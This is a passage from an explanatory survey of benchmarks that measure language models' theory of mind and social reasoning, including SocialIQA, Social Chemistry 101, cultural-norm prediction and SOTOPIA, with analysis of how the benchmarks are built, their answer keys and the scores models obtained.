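The models in these experiments are old, and even the best, the distilled DeepSeek model, had a regret of 0.906 per round in rock, paper, scissors against a partner who responded to its moves. Newer models show signs of adapting better. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises and forecast each other's actions. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale where strategic nuclear war is 1,000, and it exploited patterns in its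 opponents' behaviour. GPT-5.2's were off by 97 points and tended to underestimate aggression. Nobody knows the best move in a game like this, so regret can't be calculated from these results.

### Do a model's answers fit together?

Someone who understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should be able to predict actions from beliefs and infer beliefs from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could do both. It required the model's answers to be consistent with each other but did not require humanlike reasoning.

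In the first scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o reads what is in them, what Jason thinks is in them and which fruit he likes, then predicts which container he will open. He should choose the box unless he thinks it has only fruit he dislikes. The second scenario has the same structure but takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both.

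The researchers tested every combination of beliefs, desires and contents. In both scenarios, GPT-4o's predictions were closest to those of a rule-based model of human reasoning that uses beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions in the two scenarios were only moderately correlated, at 0.48. When it had to infer beliefs and desires from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and only 0.18 for desires.

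They then checked whether its forward and backward answers agreed. Suppose GPT-4o reads that Jason walked to the basket and infers that he thinks the box has only oranges, which he dislikes. If it then starts from that belief and that dislike, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. The strict version of the test uses Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own predictions:

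$$P(m\mid a,n)\propto P(a,n\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n is the other mental states. The lenient version accepts any inferred mental state that leads GPT-4o to predict the action Jason took. GPT-4o was far from consistent on either version.

The result is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't use one general model of how minds work. It is weaker evidence that people have something GPT-4o lacks, because the study doesn't include consistency scores for people. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is also a different sort of inconvenience from walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might treat the two scenarios differently.

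Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other models to fail too, but GPT-4o's results may not apply to its successors. GPT-5 was far more reliable in the false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, although that test was much simpler and GPT-5 could still fail on consistency.

### Making someone believe something

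*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to give Sally a belief, rather than read a story and say what she believes. The model can't persuade her by talking. It can only move people and objects and change the objects' properties, such as the temperature of a minibar.

Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model could send both into the break room, then have Liam leave before Ava does. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve second-order beliefs. The tasks build on ExploreToM, the story-generating program from the previous section. Each has a matching set of ordinary questions about a story in which the goal comes true.

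The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. These are the four strongest models' results on the 440 tasks that involve a false belief, calculated from the study's counts:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

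The four models were about equally good at answering questions, but GPT-5 was far better at acting. People performed between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, though the sample excluded anyone who had failed two easy practice tasks. GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the setting of the same tasks changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception.

GPT-5's answers also predicted its actions poorly. It got at least one question wrong on 102 of the 440 tasks, but still achieved the goal in 74 of them. Slater and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. All of these models date from 2025, so the results don't show whether the other companies' newer models have caught up.

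### Does a wrong prediction mean a failure of theory of mind?

Predicting what Mary will do requires knowledge of how people behave in shops as well as of what she believes. Judging her also requires a standard for what counts as reasonable. Playing rock, paper, scissors requires understanding the payoffs, and giving Liam a false belief requires planning. A model with adequate theory of mind could therefore still fail any of these tests. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that applied questions also require contextual, commonsense and causal knowledge.

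This defence is unconvincing for SimpleToM's behaviour questions, at least for the stronger models. The reminder contains no information about how shoppers behave, yet it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 96.9%. The model must already have been able to predict what an unsuspecting shopper would do, but it had failed to take into account that Mary was one.

The defence is stronger for the judgment questions. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o got only 42.2% of them right. In one case, Claude's answer called an action unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue". That answer may reflect a reading of "reasonable" as a good idea given all the facts, while the answer key uses it to mean sensible given what the character knew. People use the word both ways. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, and none of three strong models got above 30% on any of them, so the low scores don't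 depend on one phrasing, though the other wordings could have had the same ambiguity.

The defence is strongest for the repeated games. In one experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the most points. The simple learning program's regret was 0.083, even though it was not told the partner's move. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, Llama's regret fell from about 0.8 to under 0.25 when the researchers removed either the payoffs or the history of play from the prompt. A model that plays better with less information probably has trouble using a long prompt, which is not specifically a social problem. Riemer and colleagues would still count this as a failure of functional theory of mind,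 because they define the ability by its results, however the model reaches them.

In Slater and colleagues' tasks, trouble with planning must explain some of the failures, since three of the models could answer the questions but not achieve the goals. Beliefs also seem to add some difficulty, because every model and the human group did better on goals about plain facts, such as getting Ava into the break room, though those goals may also take fewer steps.

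People who clearly have a theory of mind don't always apply it. Gu and colleagues cite research in which adults made many errors when following instructions from someone who couldn't see all the objects the adults could see. So a model may be able to represent someone's belief even when it doesn't use it. That failure is still a good reason not to let the model act on someone's behalf without checking that it takes into account what that person knows.

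SimpleToM also makes prediction easier than usual, because its characters have one obvious thing to do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting how individual people responded. The best accuracies on its three tasks of this kind were 32.4%, 43.1% and 49.0%. No model could reach 100%, because two people with the same beliefs in the same situation may still act differently.

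## Everyday social inference: SocialIQA

SocialIQA tests social commonsense, which a model also needs to predict what Mary will do with her can of Pringles. Sap and colleagues released the benchmark with 37,588 questions, each with three answer options. The training set has 33,410 questions, the development set for trying out models has 1,954, and the test set has 2,224.

### From an event to a question

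The items start from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph that links about 24,000 short events to what people would infer from them. For example, it links "PersonX pays for PersonY's ___" to the description "generous". Here is how the event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" becomes a question:

1. A crowd worker turns it into a sentence: Alex spilled food all over the floor.
2. In the next task, a worker adds some detail (it made a huge mess) and gets a question from a template, "What will Alex want to do next?" The worker writes two right answers, such as "mop up", and two wrong ones.
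3. In a separate task, workers see the same context with a different question, "What did Alex need to do before this?" They write two right answers to it, "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". These become wrong answers to the original question.
4. The researchers pick one right answer at random and keep the two wrong answers that follow least from it.
5. Three workers answer the finished question, and five more do so if it is for the development or test set. The majority choice becomes the key, and questions without a majority drop out.

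Sap and colleagues also ran a program that looks only at style and removed the development and test questions it found easy.

The templates cover ATOMIC's nine kinds of inference, six about the main character and three about other people. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, counted them in the development set:

| What the question asks | Main character | Other people |
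|---|---|---|
| Why did they do it? | 238 | – |
| What did they need to do first? | 228 | – |
| How would you describe them? | 287 | – |
| What will happen to them? | 99 | 119 |
| How will they feel? | 223 | 192 |
| What will they want to do next? | 338 | 230 |

### Why switch the questions?

People who deliberately write wrong answers tend to write ones that sound wrong. One SocialIQA question about a woman who has just given birth includes the option that she will throw her baby at the wall, which a model can reject without reading the story. Workers who answer a switched question are trying to be right, so their answers sound like correct ones. For example, "Get ready to eat" is sensible and on topic, and it is wrong only because it comes before the spill.

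Sap and colleagues checked this with a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness, intensity and dominance (how much control they convey). On average, the switched answers differed from the right ones by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. The handwritten wrong answers differed much more in pleasantness and dominance, but not in intensity.

A drawback of this method is that a good answer to a related question can also be a defensible answer to the one asked. In one item, Jesse is pet sitting for Addison and goes to the house to walk the dog. The question asked is what Jesse needs to do before this. The answer marked correct is "get a key from Addison", but many people would feed the dog first, which is another option.

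### How much the answers give away

The best model in 2019 was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. After training on the 33,410 training questions it scored 64.5% on the test set, while people scored 84.4%. Sap and colleagues then hid parts of the input and measured accuracy on the development set:

| What BERT-large could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0% |
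| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Context and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

With only three short phrases to go on, and no idea what had happened or what the question was, the model was still 12 points above chance. One way to read these figures is to suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest:

$$\text{accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k}{3}$$

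An accuracy of 45.5% then corresponds to answering about 18% of the questions without guessing, and 66.0% to about 49%. The options alone could therefore account for more than a third of the questions BERT-large seemed to answer without guessing, although a model given the story may use it to get those same questions right. So we can't assume that accuracy above the 33.3% expected from guessing on SocialIQA comes entirely from social inference.

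A high answers-only score doesn't always mean that a model used a crude shortcut, either. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested larger models on other multiple-choice benchmarks and found that they could sometimes infer the missing question from the options, which takes some reasoning, though not the kind the benchmark is meant to measure. BERT-large had also seen thousands of SocialIQA answers in training and could learn what correct ones look like. A chatbot that has never trained on the benchmark would have less information to guess from, so the 45.5% may not apply to it.

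### GPT-3 and the people at the edge of the story

In 2022, Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on SocialIQA and ToMi without training it for either test. The prompt included up to 35 solved examples, and they took the option that GPT-3 rated the most probable continuation as its answer. Its best score on SocialIQA was 55%, more than 30 points below the human score. Models trained on the benchmark had already done far better, and one scored 83% on the test set in 2021.

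GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about people other than the main character. In one story, Aubrey is making extra money by babysitting Tracy's kids for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might do. Tracy is more likely to tell Aubrey that she appreciates the help. In 2019, BERT-large made the same kind of mistake when it predicted that the winner of an arm-wrestling match would feel ashamed.

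Sap and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training text. Most writing follows one protagonist, so it describes the protagonist's feelings more than anyone else's. They also mention another possible explanation, that GPT-3 may have lost track of whom the pronouns referred to.

On ToMi, GPT-3 answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions correctly, but at most 60% of the questions about what characters believe. Guessing would get 50% of the belief questions right.

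Borchmann (2024, *In Case You Missed It*) disputes the comparison with people on SocialIQA, because GPT-3 scored each option without seeing the other two, whereas people see all three and choose the best. Borchmann ran later models both ways. Llama 3 70B got 51.2% when it considered the options separately and 72.9% when it saw them together, and the best models came within about five points of people. This is a strong objection to using such scores as evidence that models lack social commonsense. GPT-3 itself might not have done better with all three options, though. When Sap and colleagues showed all three to several OpenAI models in a 2023 update to their study, the older models did no better than chance.

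In the same update, GPT-4 scored 79.3% on a sample of 400 SocialIQA questions. It still scored 7 points lower on questions about other people than on questions about the main character. Sap and colleagues warn that the overall score may be inflated, because OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that contains SocialIQA's development set.

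### Does SocialIQA still separate models?

It still separates weak models from strong ones, but hardly separates the strong ones from each other. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, ran a range of models on eight social benchmarks. EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, is included here for comparison:

| Model | SocialIQA | EmoBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 80.3% |
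| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 53.1% |

The scores of o3 and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, differ by only 8.4 points on SocialIQA. This is their smallest gap on any of the eight benchmarks, compared with 27 points on EmoBench. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 would be about four questions on the full development set.

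The prompt can affect the score more than the choice of model does. An instruction to reason step by step lowered o3's score to 79.6%, below DeepSeek-R1's, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 46.2% to 75.7%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, gives scores between 73.4% and 83.3% for twelve small models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored highest, slightly above GPT-5's score in the table. This does not show that Qwen3 understands people better than GPT-5 does, because the two teams set up the test differently, and near the ceiling such differences are enough to reorder the models.

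Faulty questions may partly explain why scores cluster in the low 80s. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, call SocialIQA noisy and say several of its questions don't test what they are supposed to. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, audited it and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers.

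Removing bad questions doesn't seem to change which models score highest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared the roughly 2,000 development questions with a filtered set of about 1,300, using 23 open models. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, and scores on the filtered set were no better at predicting performance on other tasks.

### What would a score above the human figure mean?

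o3 and GPT-5 are within two points of the 84.4% that people scored on the test set, and about four points short of the 86.9% they scored on the development set. A later model could easily pass both. As with ToMBench, that need not mean it reads people better, and SocialIQA's majority-vote key makes the human score easier to beat.

Suppose that on every question each person has an 80% chance of picking the popular option and a 10% chance of picking each of the other two. Five people vote, and the question stays in the dataset if at least three of them agree. The popular option will then be marked correct on about 98% of the remaining questions. A model that always picks the popular option scores 98%, while a new group of people who answer with the same probabilities as the voters average about 79%. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the people sometimes picking a less popular option.

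A score above the human figure would therefore mean that the model predicts the majority's choice more often than an individual does. This is useful for guessing how most people will react to a remark, but less so for understanding a particular person, who may well be in the minority.

Dropping the questions without a majority also raises both scores, but it removes the situations that people find hard to interpret. Even among the remaining questions, the majority may be weaker than the answer key suggests. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had new participants rate each option for 30 questions on a sliding scale, and their responses matched the key only 68% of the time.

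### Reading minds or knowing what usually happens

About 62% of SocialIQA's development questions ask about a motive, a feeling or a want, but some of them, like the one about Alex's spill, don't require the model to infer a mental state.

Questions about what had to happen first require even less inference about the people involved. Jesse must get a key from Addison because houses have locks. In another item, Kai has used Will's computer to buy something from Amazon and returned the computer, and will now wait for the package, as anyone would after ordering online.

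Other items come closer to requiring a model to reason about someone's mind. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model must say why. The answer, so that nobody else can hear, depends on what Jordan wants to keep from other people. In another, Kai gives Ash some bread for a sandwich, and the model must say how Kai feels. Kai is glad to have helped, while "appreciative" would suit Ash. The model must keep the two people's points of view apart, which GPT-3 often failed to do.

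None of these examples involves a false belief. A model could assume that every character knows everything in the story and still choose correctly, whereas on ToMi the same assumption produces a wrong answer to every first-order false-belief question. The spill example would test belief tracking if the food slid off the counter after Alex had left the kitchen, because Alex wouldn't know about the spill and so wouldn't want to mop it up. SocialIQA doesn't pair its questions with altered versions like this, so its scores can't show whether a model would distinguish between the two.

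In the 2023 update, GPT-4 scored 79.3% on SocialIQA but only 59% on ToMi's questions about beliefs, slightly below GPT-3.5's score. The large improvement on everyday situations had not yet carried over to questions that depend on who saw an object move.

Gevers and Daelemans found that scores on a set of four commonsense benchmarks, including SocialIQA, helped predict how well a model from an unfamiliar family would do on false-belief stories, but not how well it would do on sarcasm. However, scores on a set of algebra, logic and college mathematics questions also tracked the false-belief results, and SocialIQA had no clear advantage over the other commonsense benchmarks in predicting social tasks. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on non-social tests, none of the links between single benchmarks and tasks remained statistically reliable. They tested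 only 23 models, so a modest link could have gone undetected. On present evidence, though, a higher SocialIQA score mostly indicates a better model in general.

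## Social norms and disagreement over the right answer: Social Chemistry 101

Social Chemistry 101, released a year after SocialIQA, keeps the kind of disagreements that SocialIQA removes by majority vote. It is mainly a corpus, a large collection of text for study and for training models. Forbes and colleagues also made it usable as a test by holding back a tenth of the situations to see whether models could write suitable rules for them.

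### Where the rules come from

The corpus starts from about 104,000 situations, each a single sentence or title:

| Source | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A Reddit forum for confessions | 32,000 | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
| ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories | 30,000 | "Clark Ryder was proud of his job as a photojournalist." |
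| The advice column Dear Abby | 12,000 | "Man With Breast Cancer Experiences Extra Stress" |

Well over half of the situations come from the two forums, which are mostly about moral dilemmas and personal conflicts. The corpus therefore covers contested behaviour much more thoroughly than routine behaviour.

Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, averaging ten words each. They were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, and had to make sense on its own. For a situation about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" is a valid rule, but "Boats are expensive" is not, because it contains no judgment.

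### The blender rule, attribute by attribute

Workers then broke each rule down into what Forbes and colleagues count as 12 attributes. The form itself has eleven multiple-choice labels and two short texts. Here is how a worker might fill it in for "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", if the situation is that the narrator's roommate did so:

| Attribute | Choices | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
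| **About the rule** | | |
| Category | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Social norm |
| Moral foundations | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, or none | Care |
| How many people would agree with the rule | Five steps, from almost nobody to almost everybody | About 75–90% |
| Who should follow it | Anyone in the situation | The roommate |
| **About the action** | | |
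| Action | Free text | Running a blender at 5am |
| Original judgment | Free text | It's rude |
| Agency | Something you do, or something that happens to you | Something you do |
| Social judgment | Five steps, from very bad to very good | Bad |
| How many people would agree with that judgment | The same five steps as above | About 75–90% |
| Legality | Illegal, tolerated, legal | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure against |
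| Whom the action concerns | Anyone in the situation | The roommate |
| Whether that person is doing it | Five steps, from explicitly not to explicitly | Explicitly |

Two careful workers could fill in this form differently. The legality question is about the law where the worker lives, so a worker in a town with a noise ordinance might choose "tolerated". Cultural pressure depends on what the worker and the people around them feel.

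Workers label the social judgment that the rule expresses, not their own opinion, and use the agreement label to show how widely people share it. Forbes and colleagues give the example "Murdering people is great", for which a worker would have to label the action "very good" and the agreement "almost nobody". If a model were trained on the judgment labels alone, this example would teach it that murdering people is very good.

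### Multiplying judgment by agreement

To plot the rules on a graph, Forbes and colleagues turned both labels into numbers and multiplied them:

$$x = j\times a,\qquad j\in\{-2,-1,0,1,2\},\quad a\in\{0,1,2,3,4\}$$

Here j is the social judgment, from very bad to very good, and a is the expected agreement, from almost nobody to almost everybody. The result runs from −8, for actions that nearly everyone considers very bad, to +8. With the labels above, the blender rule gets −1 × 3 = −3.

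The graph shows that people feel no social pressure for or against some actions they consider good or bad, but do feel pressure about some they consider morally neutral.

But the labels are ranks, and the step from "OK" to "bad" may not be as large as the step from "bad" to "very bad". Forbes and colleagues warn in a footnote that treating such ranks as numbers is "an abuse of notation", and that multiplying them is even more of one. They offer the graphs only as illustrations.

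The warning matters because a test that used x as its answer key would confuse settled norms with controversies, which the corpus is meant to keep apart. An action that nearly everyone calls bad gets −1 × 4 = −4, and so does one that half of people call very bad (−2 × 2). Likewise, "Murdering people is great" gets 2 × 0 = 0, the same as an action that everyone considers ordinary.

### Writing rules and predicting labels

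Forbes and colleagues trained several language models from 2018 and 2019, including GPT-2 XL and T5, on the corpus. The models learned to write a rule for a situation, to predict a rule's attributes, and to do both together. The main evaluation used two versions of the writing task. In the easier version, the model picks the attributes and writes a rule to match. In the harder one, it has to write a rule that fits attributes from a human worker, such as "bad" and "pressure against".

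Human raters scored each rule's relevance to the situation from 1 to 3. The scores for matching the attributes are micro-F1 scores:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of labels that match, FP the number of extra labels and FN the number of missing ones. "Micro" means that each count is summed across all labels before the division. If every rule has exactly one label for an attribute, micro-F1 is the share of labels that match.

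The paper's summary puts the scores for different attributes between 0.28 and 0.91, which matches GPT-2 XL's lowest and highest results. Those numbers mean little without the scores for a rule picked at random from the corpus. These are the results for the harder version:

| Attribute | Random rule | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Moral foundations | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
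| Category | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Agreement with the judgment | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Whether the person is doing it | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The top score, 0.91, is for agency in the easier version, where a random rule scored 0.90. Most rules are presumably about things people choose to do, so almost any rule fits. The 0.28 score, though low, is a much bigger improvement over chance. On legality, the model did no better than a random rule.

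The models did best on relevance. T5's rules averaged 2.77 out of 3 and GPT-2 XL's averaged 2.65, compared with 1.20 for random rules. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Forbes and colleagues also used BLEU, which automatically scores how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written one, but it suits this task badly. In a talk on the corpus, one situation is "Paying off my husband's loans without asking". The human rule is that you should help your partner financially, while the model's is that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances. The model's rule shares few words with the human one and points towards the opposite verdict, but many people would accept both.

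### Later uses of the corpus

Researchers have mostly used Social Chemistry 101 as source material for other work. SOTOPIA draws on it for some of its role-play scenarios and includes a score for following social rules. SUITE, a 2026 benchmark described below, adapts the Social Chemistry framework to classify the principles behind people's moral verdicts.

In *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, Lee and Goldwasser (2022) used Social Chemistry 101 to predict how 30 very active Reddit users would judge situations from "Am I the Asshole?". Most situations had too few rules, usually all on one side, so the researchers added rules with the judgment reversed ("It is okay" became "It is not okay"). This gave every situation five rules and both points of view.

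Their best model scored 61.1 on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", compared with 48.8 for guessing and 58.6 for a model that saw only the situation. Most of the small improvement came from the users' earlier comments. Leaving out the rules of thumb lowered the score by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

### Conflicting rules and the people who wrote them

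One situation in the corpus is "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex". A worker wrote that it is okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Another rule for it is "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with." Neither rule is a mistake, but a benchmark with one correct rule per situation would have to reject one of them, so a model could lose marks for a sensible answer.

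Only 137 people wrote and labelled the rules. Of them, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. To test how much the labels depend on who gives them, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women and people in cities expected slightly more agreement with the judgments than men and people in rural areas did. Because the workers were a fairly uniform group, these differences give little idea of how people elsewhere would answer.

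### Norms in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader survey, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of ten situations, 150 scenarios in total.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, then had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the average rating of every scenario in every society. The differences the models predicted between societies were, on average, only 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey.

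The models were also poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the models' predictions with the survey averages across societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on talking or reading a newspaper. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

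When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these answers weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own version of American norms.

Prompting in the local language helped only modestly. The survey samples consisted mostly of students, but GPT-5 did hardly any better when the prompt specified students. The study can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. A general tendency to give cautious ratings is an unlikely cause, because within each society the models' ratings were more spread out than people's.

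Models do much better on American norms alone. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compares models with individual participants on the same scenarios and finds that the models came closer to the average rating than most people did. By that measure, anyone who honestly reports a minority opinion counts as inaccurate. Together, the two results suggest that a high score on a North American answer key is weak evidence of how well a model will predict Algerian norms, or even of whether it can distinguish them from Saudi norms. In the 2026 study, none of the four models recovered the difference between those two countries, in English or in Arabic.

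### How often people reject the answer key

Disagreement also affects benchmarks unrelated to norms. The first version of the study by Ying and colleagues, whose SocialIQA results appear in the previous section, covered 30 items from each of ten tasks, which did not include Social Chemistry 101. Eight tasks came from BIG-Bench: SocialIQA, moral permissibility, simple ethical questions, social support, irony, dark humour, reasoning about fantasy worlds, and deciding whether the same film character speaks two lines. The other two were BigToM and ToMBench's ambiguous stories.

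On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the answer key. Fewer than half agreed with it on 80 of the 300 items (26.7%). A later version of the study reports agreement by task, excluding the film dialogue. Agreement ranges from 45% on social support to 88% on simple ethical questions, with 82% on BigToM and 53% on the ambiguous stories.

Some of the answer keys are doubtful, so we can't conclude that people deeply disagree about a quarter of all benchmark items. For example, one social support item consists of the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", without context. Most participants found it supportive, but the key labels it "unsupportive". The number of options also affects how to interpret low agreement with the key. If fewer than half of people choose the marked answer to a question with two options, most people reject it. With four options,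 as in the ambiguous stories, an answer that 45% choose could still be the most popular.

Some irony and fantasy questions do divide people. Nearly all participants were confident in their answers on these, but they clustered at opposite ends of the scale, so an average rating would wrongly suggest that everyone was unsure.

### Asking what one person thinks

One way to deal with disagreement is to ask about a particular person. SUITE, which Mo and colleagues describe in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), does this with 38 users of "Am I the Asshole?". The model reads a user's earlier comments, then a new situation, and answers multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

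- **Stance:** does this user think the person was in the wrong?
- **Evidence:** which facts does the user base the verdict on?
- **Warrant:** which principle connects the facts to the verdict, such as fairness, privacy or loyalty?

Users disagree with each other, but each has written down a verdict, so the questions have right answers. Two annotators gave identical labels to 106 of 112 sampled cases.

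The key control is to swap in another user's comments. A model that understands the individual should do worse with the wrong person's history.

| Model | Right history | No history | Someone else's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.1% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 40.1% | 53.7% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that a user's history helps models match that user's reasoning, but the table offers little support for this. LLaMA gained 13 points from having a history, but it didn't matter whose, so it may just have learned what verdicts on the forum look like. Its scores with the right and wrong histories are identical on all three kinds of question, yet the overall figures differ, so the table may contain an error. The two Qwen models did better with the right history, but only by about seven questions for one and ten for the other,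 out of 227. SUITE is well designed, but it needs many more questions and should be tested on stronger models.

### One answer or a spread of answers?

Suppose 100 people judge whether Marek was wrong to move Ruth's bicycle into the yard without telling her. Sixty call it bad, 30 call it OK and 10 call it good, because he cleared the hallway. Three models estimate how people will answer:

| | Bad | OK | Good | Matches the majority? | Distance from people |
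|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Model B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Model C | 45% | 50% | 5% | No | 0.20 |

The distance is half the sum of the differences between the model's shares and people's:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

For model A, the distance is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Majority scoring ranks A level with B and ahead of C, but scoring on the spread ranks C ahead of A, because A's prediction does not account for the four in ten people who would disagree with its verdict.

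The main argument for a single answer is that it is clear and easy to mark. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that test labels should be reliably correct, and that legitimate disagreement between annotators threatens this. On such items, as with SocialIQA's majority-vote key, a model can look superhuman just by predicting the most common answer. Keeping only items with a clear answer would avoid this problem, but in a test of norms it would also remove the case of the boyfriend and his ex, along with many of the situations in which people most want advice.

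The majority label isn't reliable on divided items either. If 60% of people favour one of two answers and five workers vote, the less popular answer wins about 32% of the time.

Ying and colleagues argue for comparing models with the full distribution of human answers, on questions of language and social inference as well as morality. They add that a model should reproduce this distribution by simulating people who each answer consistently, since a single model that varies its answers at random could produce the same percentages.

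Their proposal makes sense for norms, where disagreement is part of what the model should know, but less so for ToMi or Hi-ToM, where a single answer is better. If 15% of people lose track of the potato, a model that matches the spread of human answers has copied a mistake. Even for norms, a spread describes only the people sampled, and it doesn't show whether Ruth is one of the 60 who would mind.

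Measuring the spread also takes many raters. With 50 raters, the number Forbes and colleagues used for their 400 rules, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the gap between people's answers about the bicycle and model C's prediction.

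## Role-played conversations with private goals: SOTOPIA

SOTOPIA tests how well models handle conversations. Someone can know what most people would call rude and still handle an awkward conversation badly. Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-4 samples from older datasets, including SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101, and had it write scenarios in which two people each want something. They corrected the scenarios by hand and discarded about a tenth, leaving 90. GPT-4 also created 40 characters, each with a job, a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. Five different pairs of characters play each scenario, for a total of 450 tasks.

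### One episode: the antique chair

An episode is a single role-played conversation. In the antique chair sale, both players know the asking price of $100, but only the buyer knows about the $80 goal and only the seller knows about the $90 one. Both players receive a full profile of their own character. How much they see of the other's profile depends on the relationship:

| Relationship | What a player sees of the other's profile |
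|---|---|
| Family, friends or romantic partners | Everything except secrets |
| Acquaintances | Name, occupation, pronouns and public information |
| Strangers | Nothing |

This affects which tactics make sense. In another task, a character wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. If the partner's profile shows a respect for convention, saying that texting is bad manners may work. If the partner is good at understanding feelings, saying that the texting hurts may work better. A stranger would have to learn the partner's traits by talking.

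On each turn, a player can write what the character says or does, such as making an offer, nodding or sitting down to test the chair. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 20 turns because people could normally finish most of the tasks by then.

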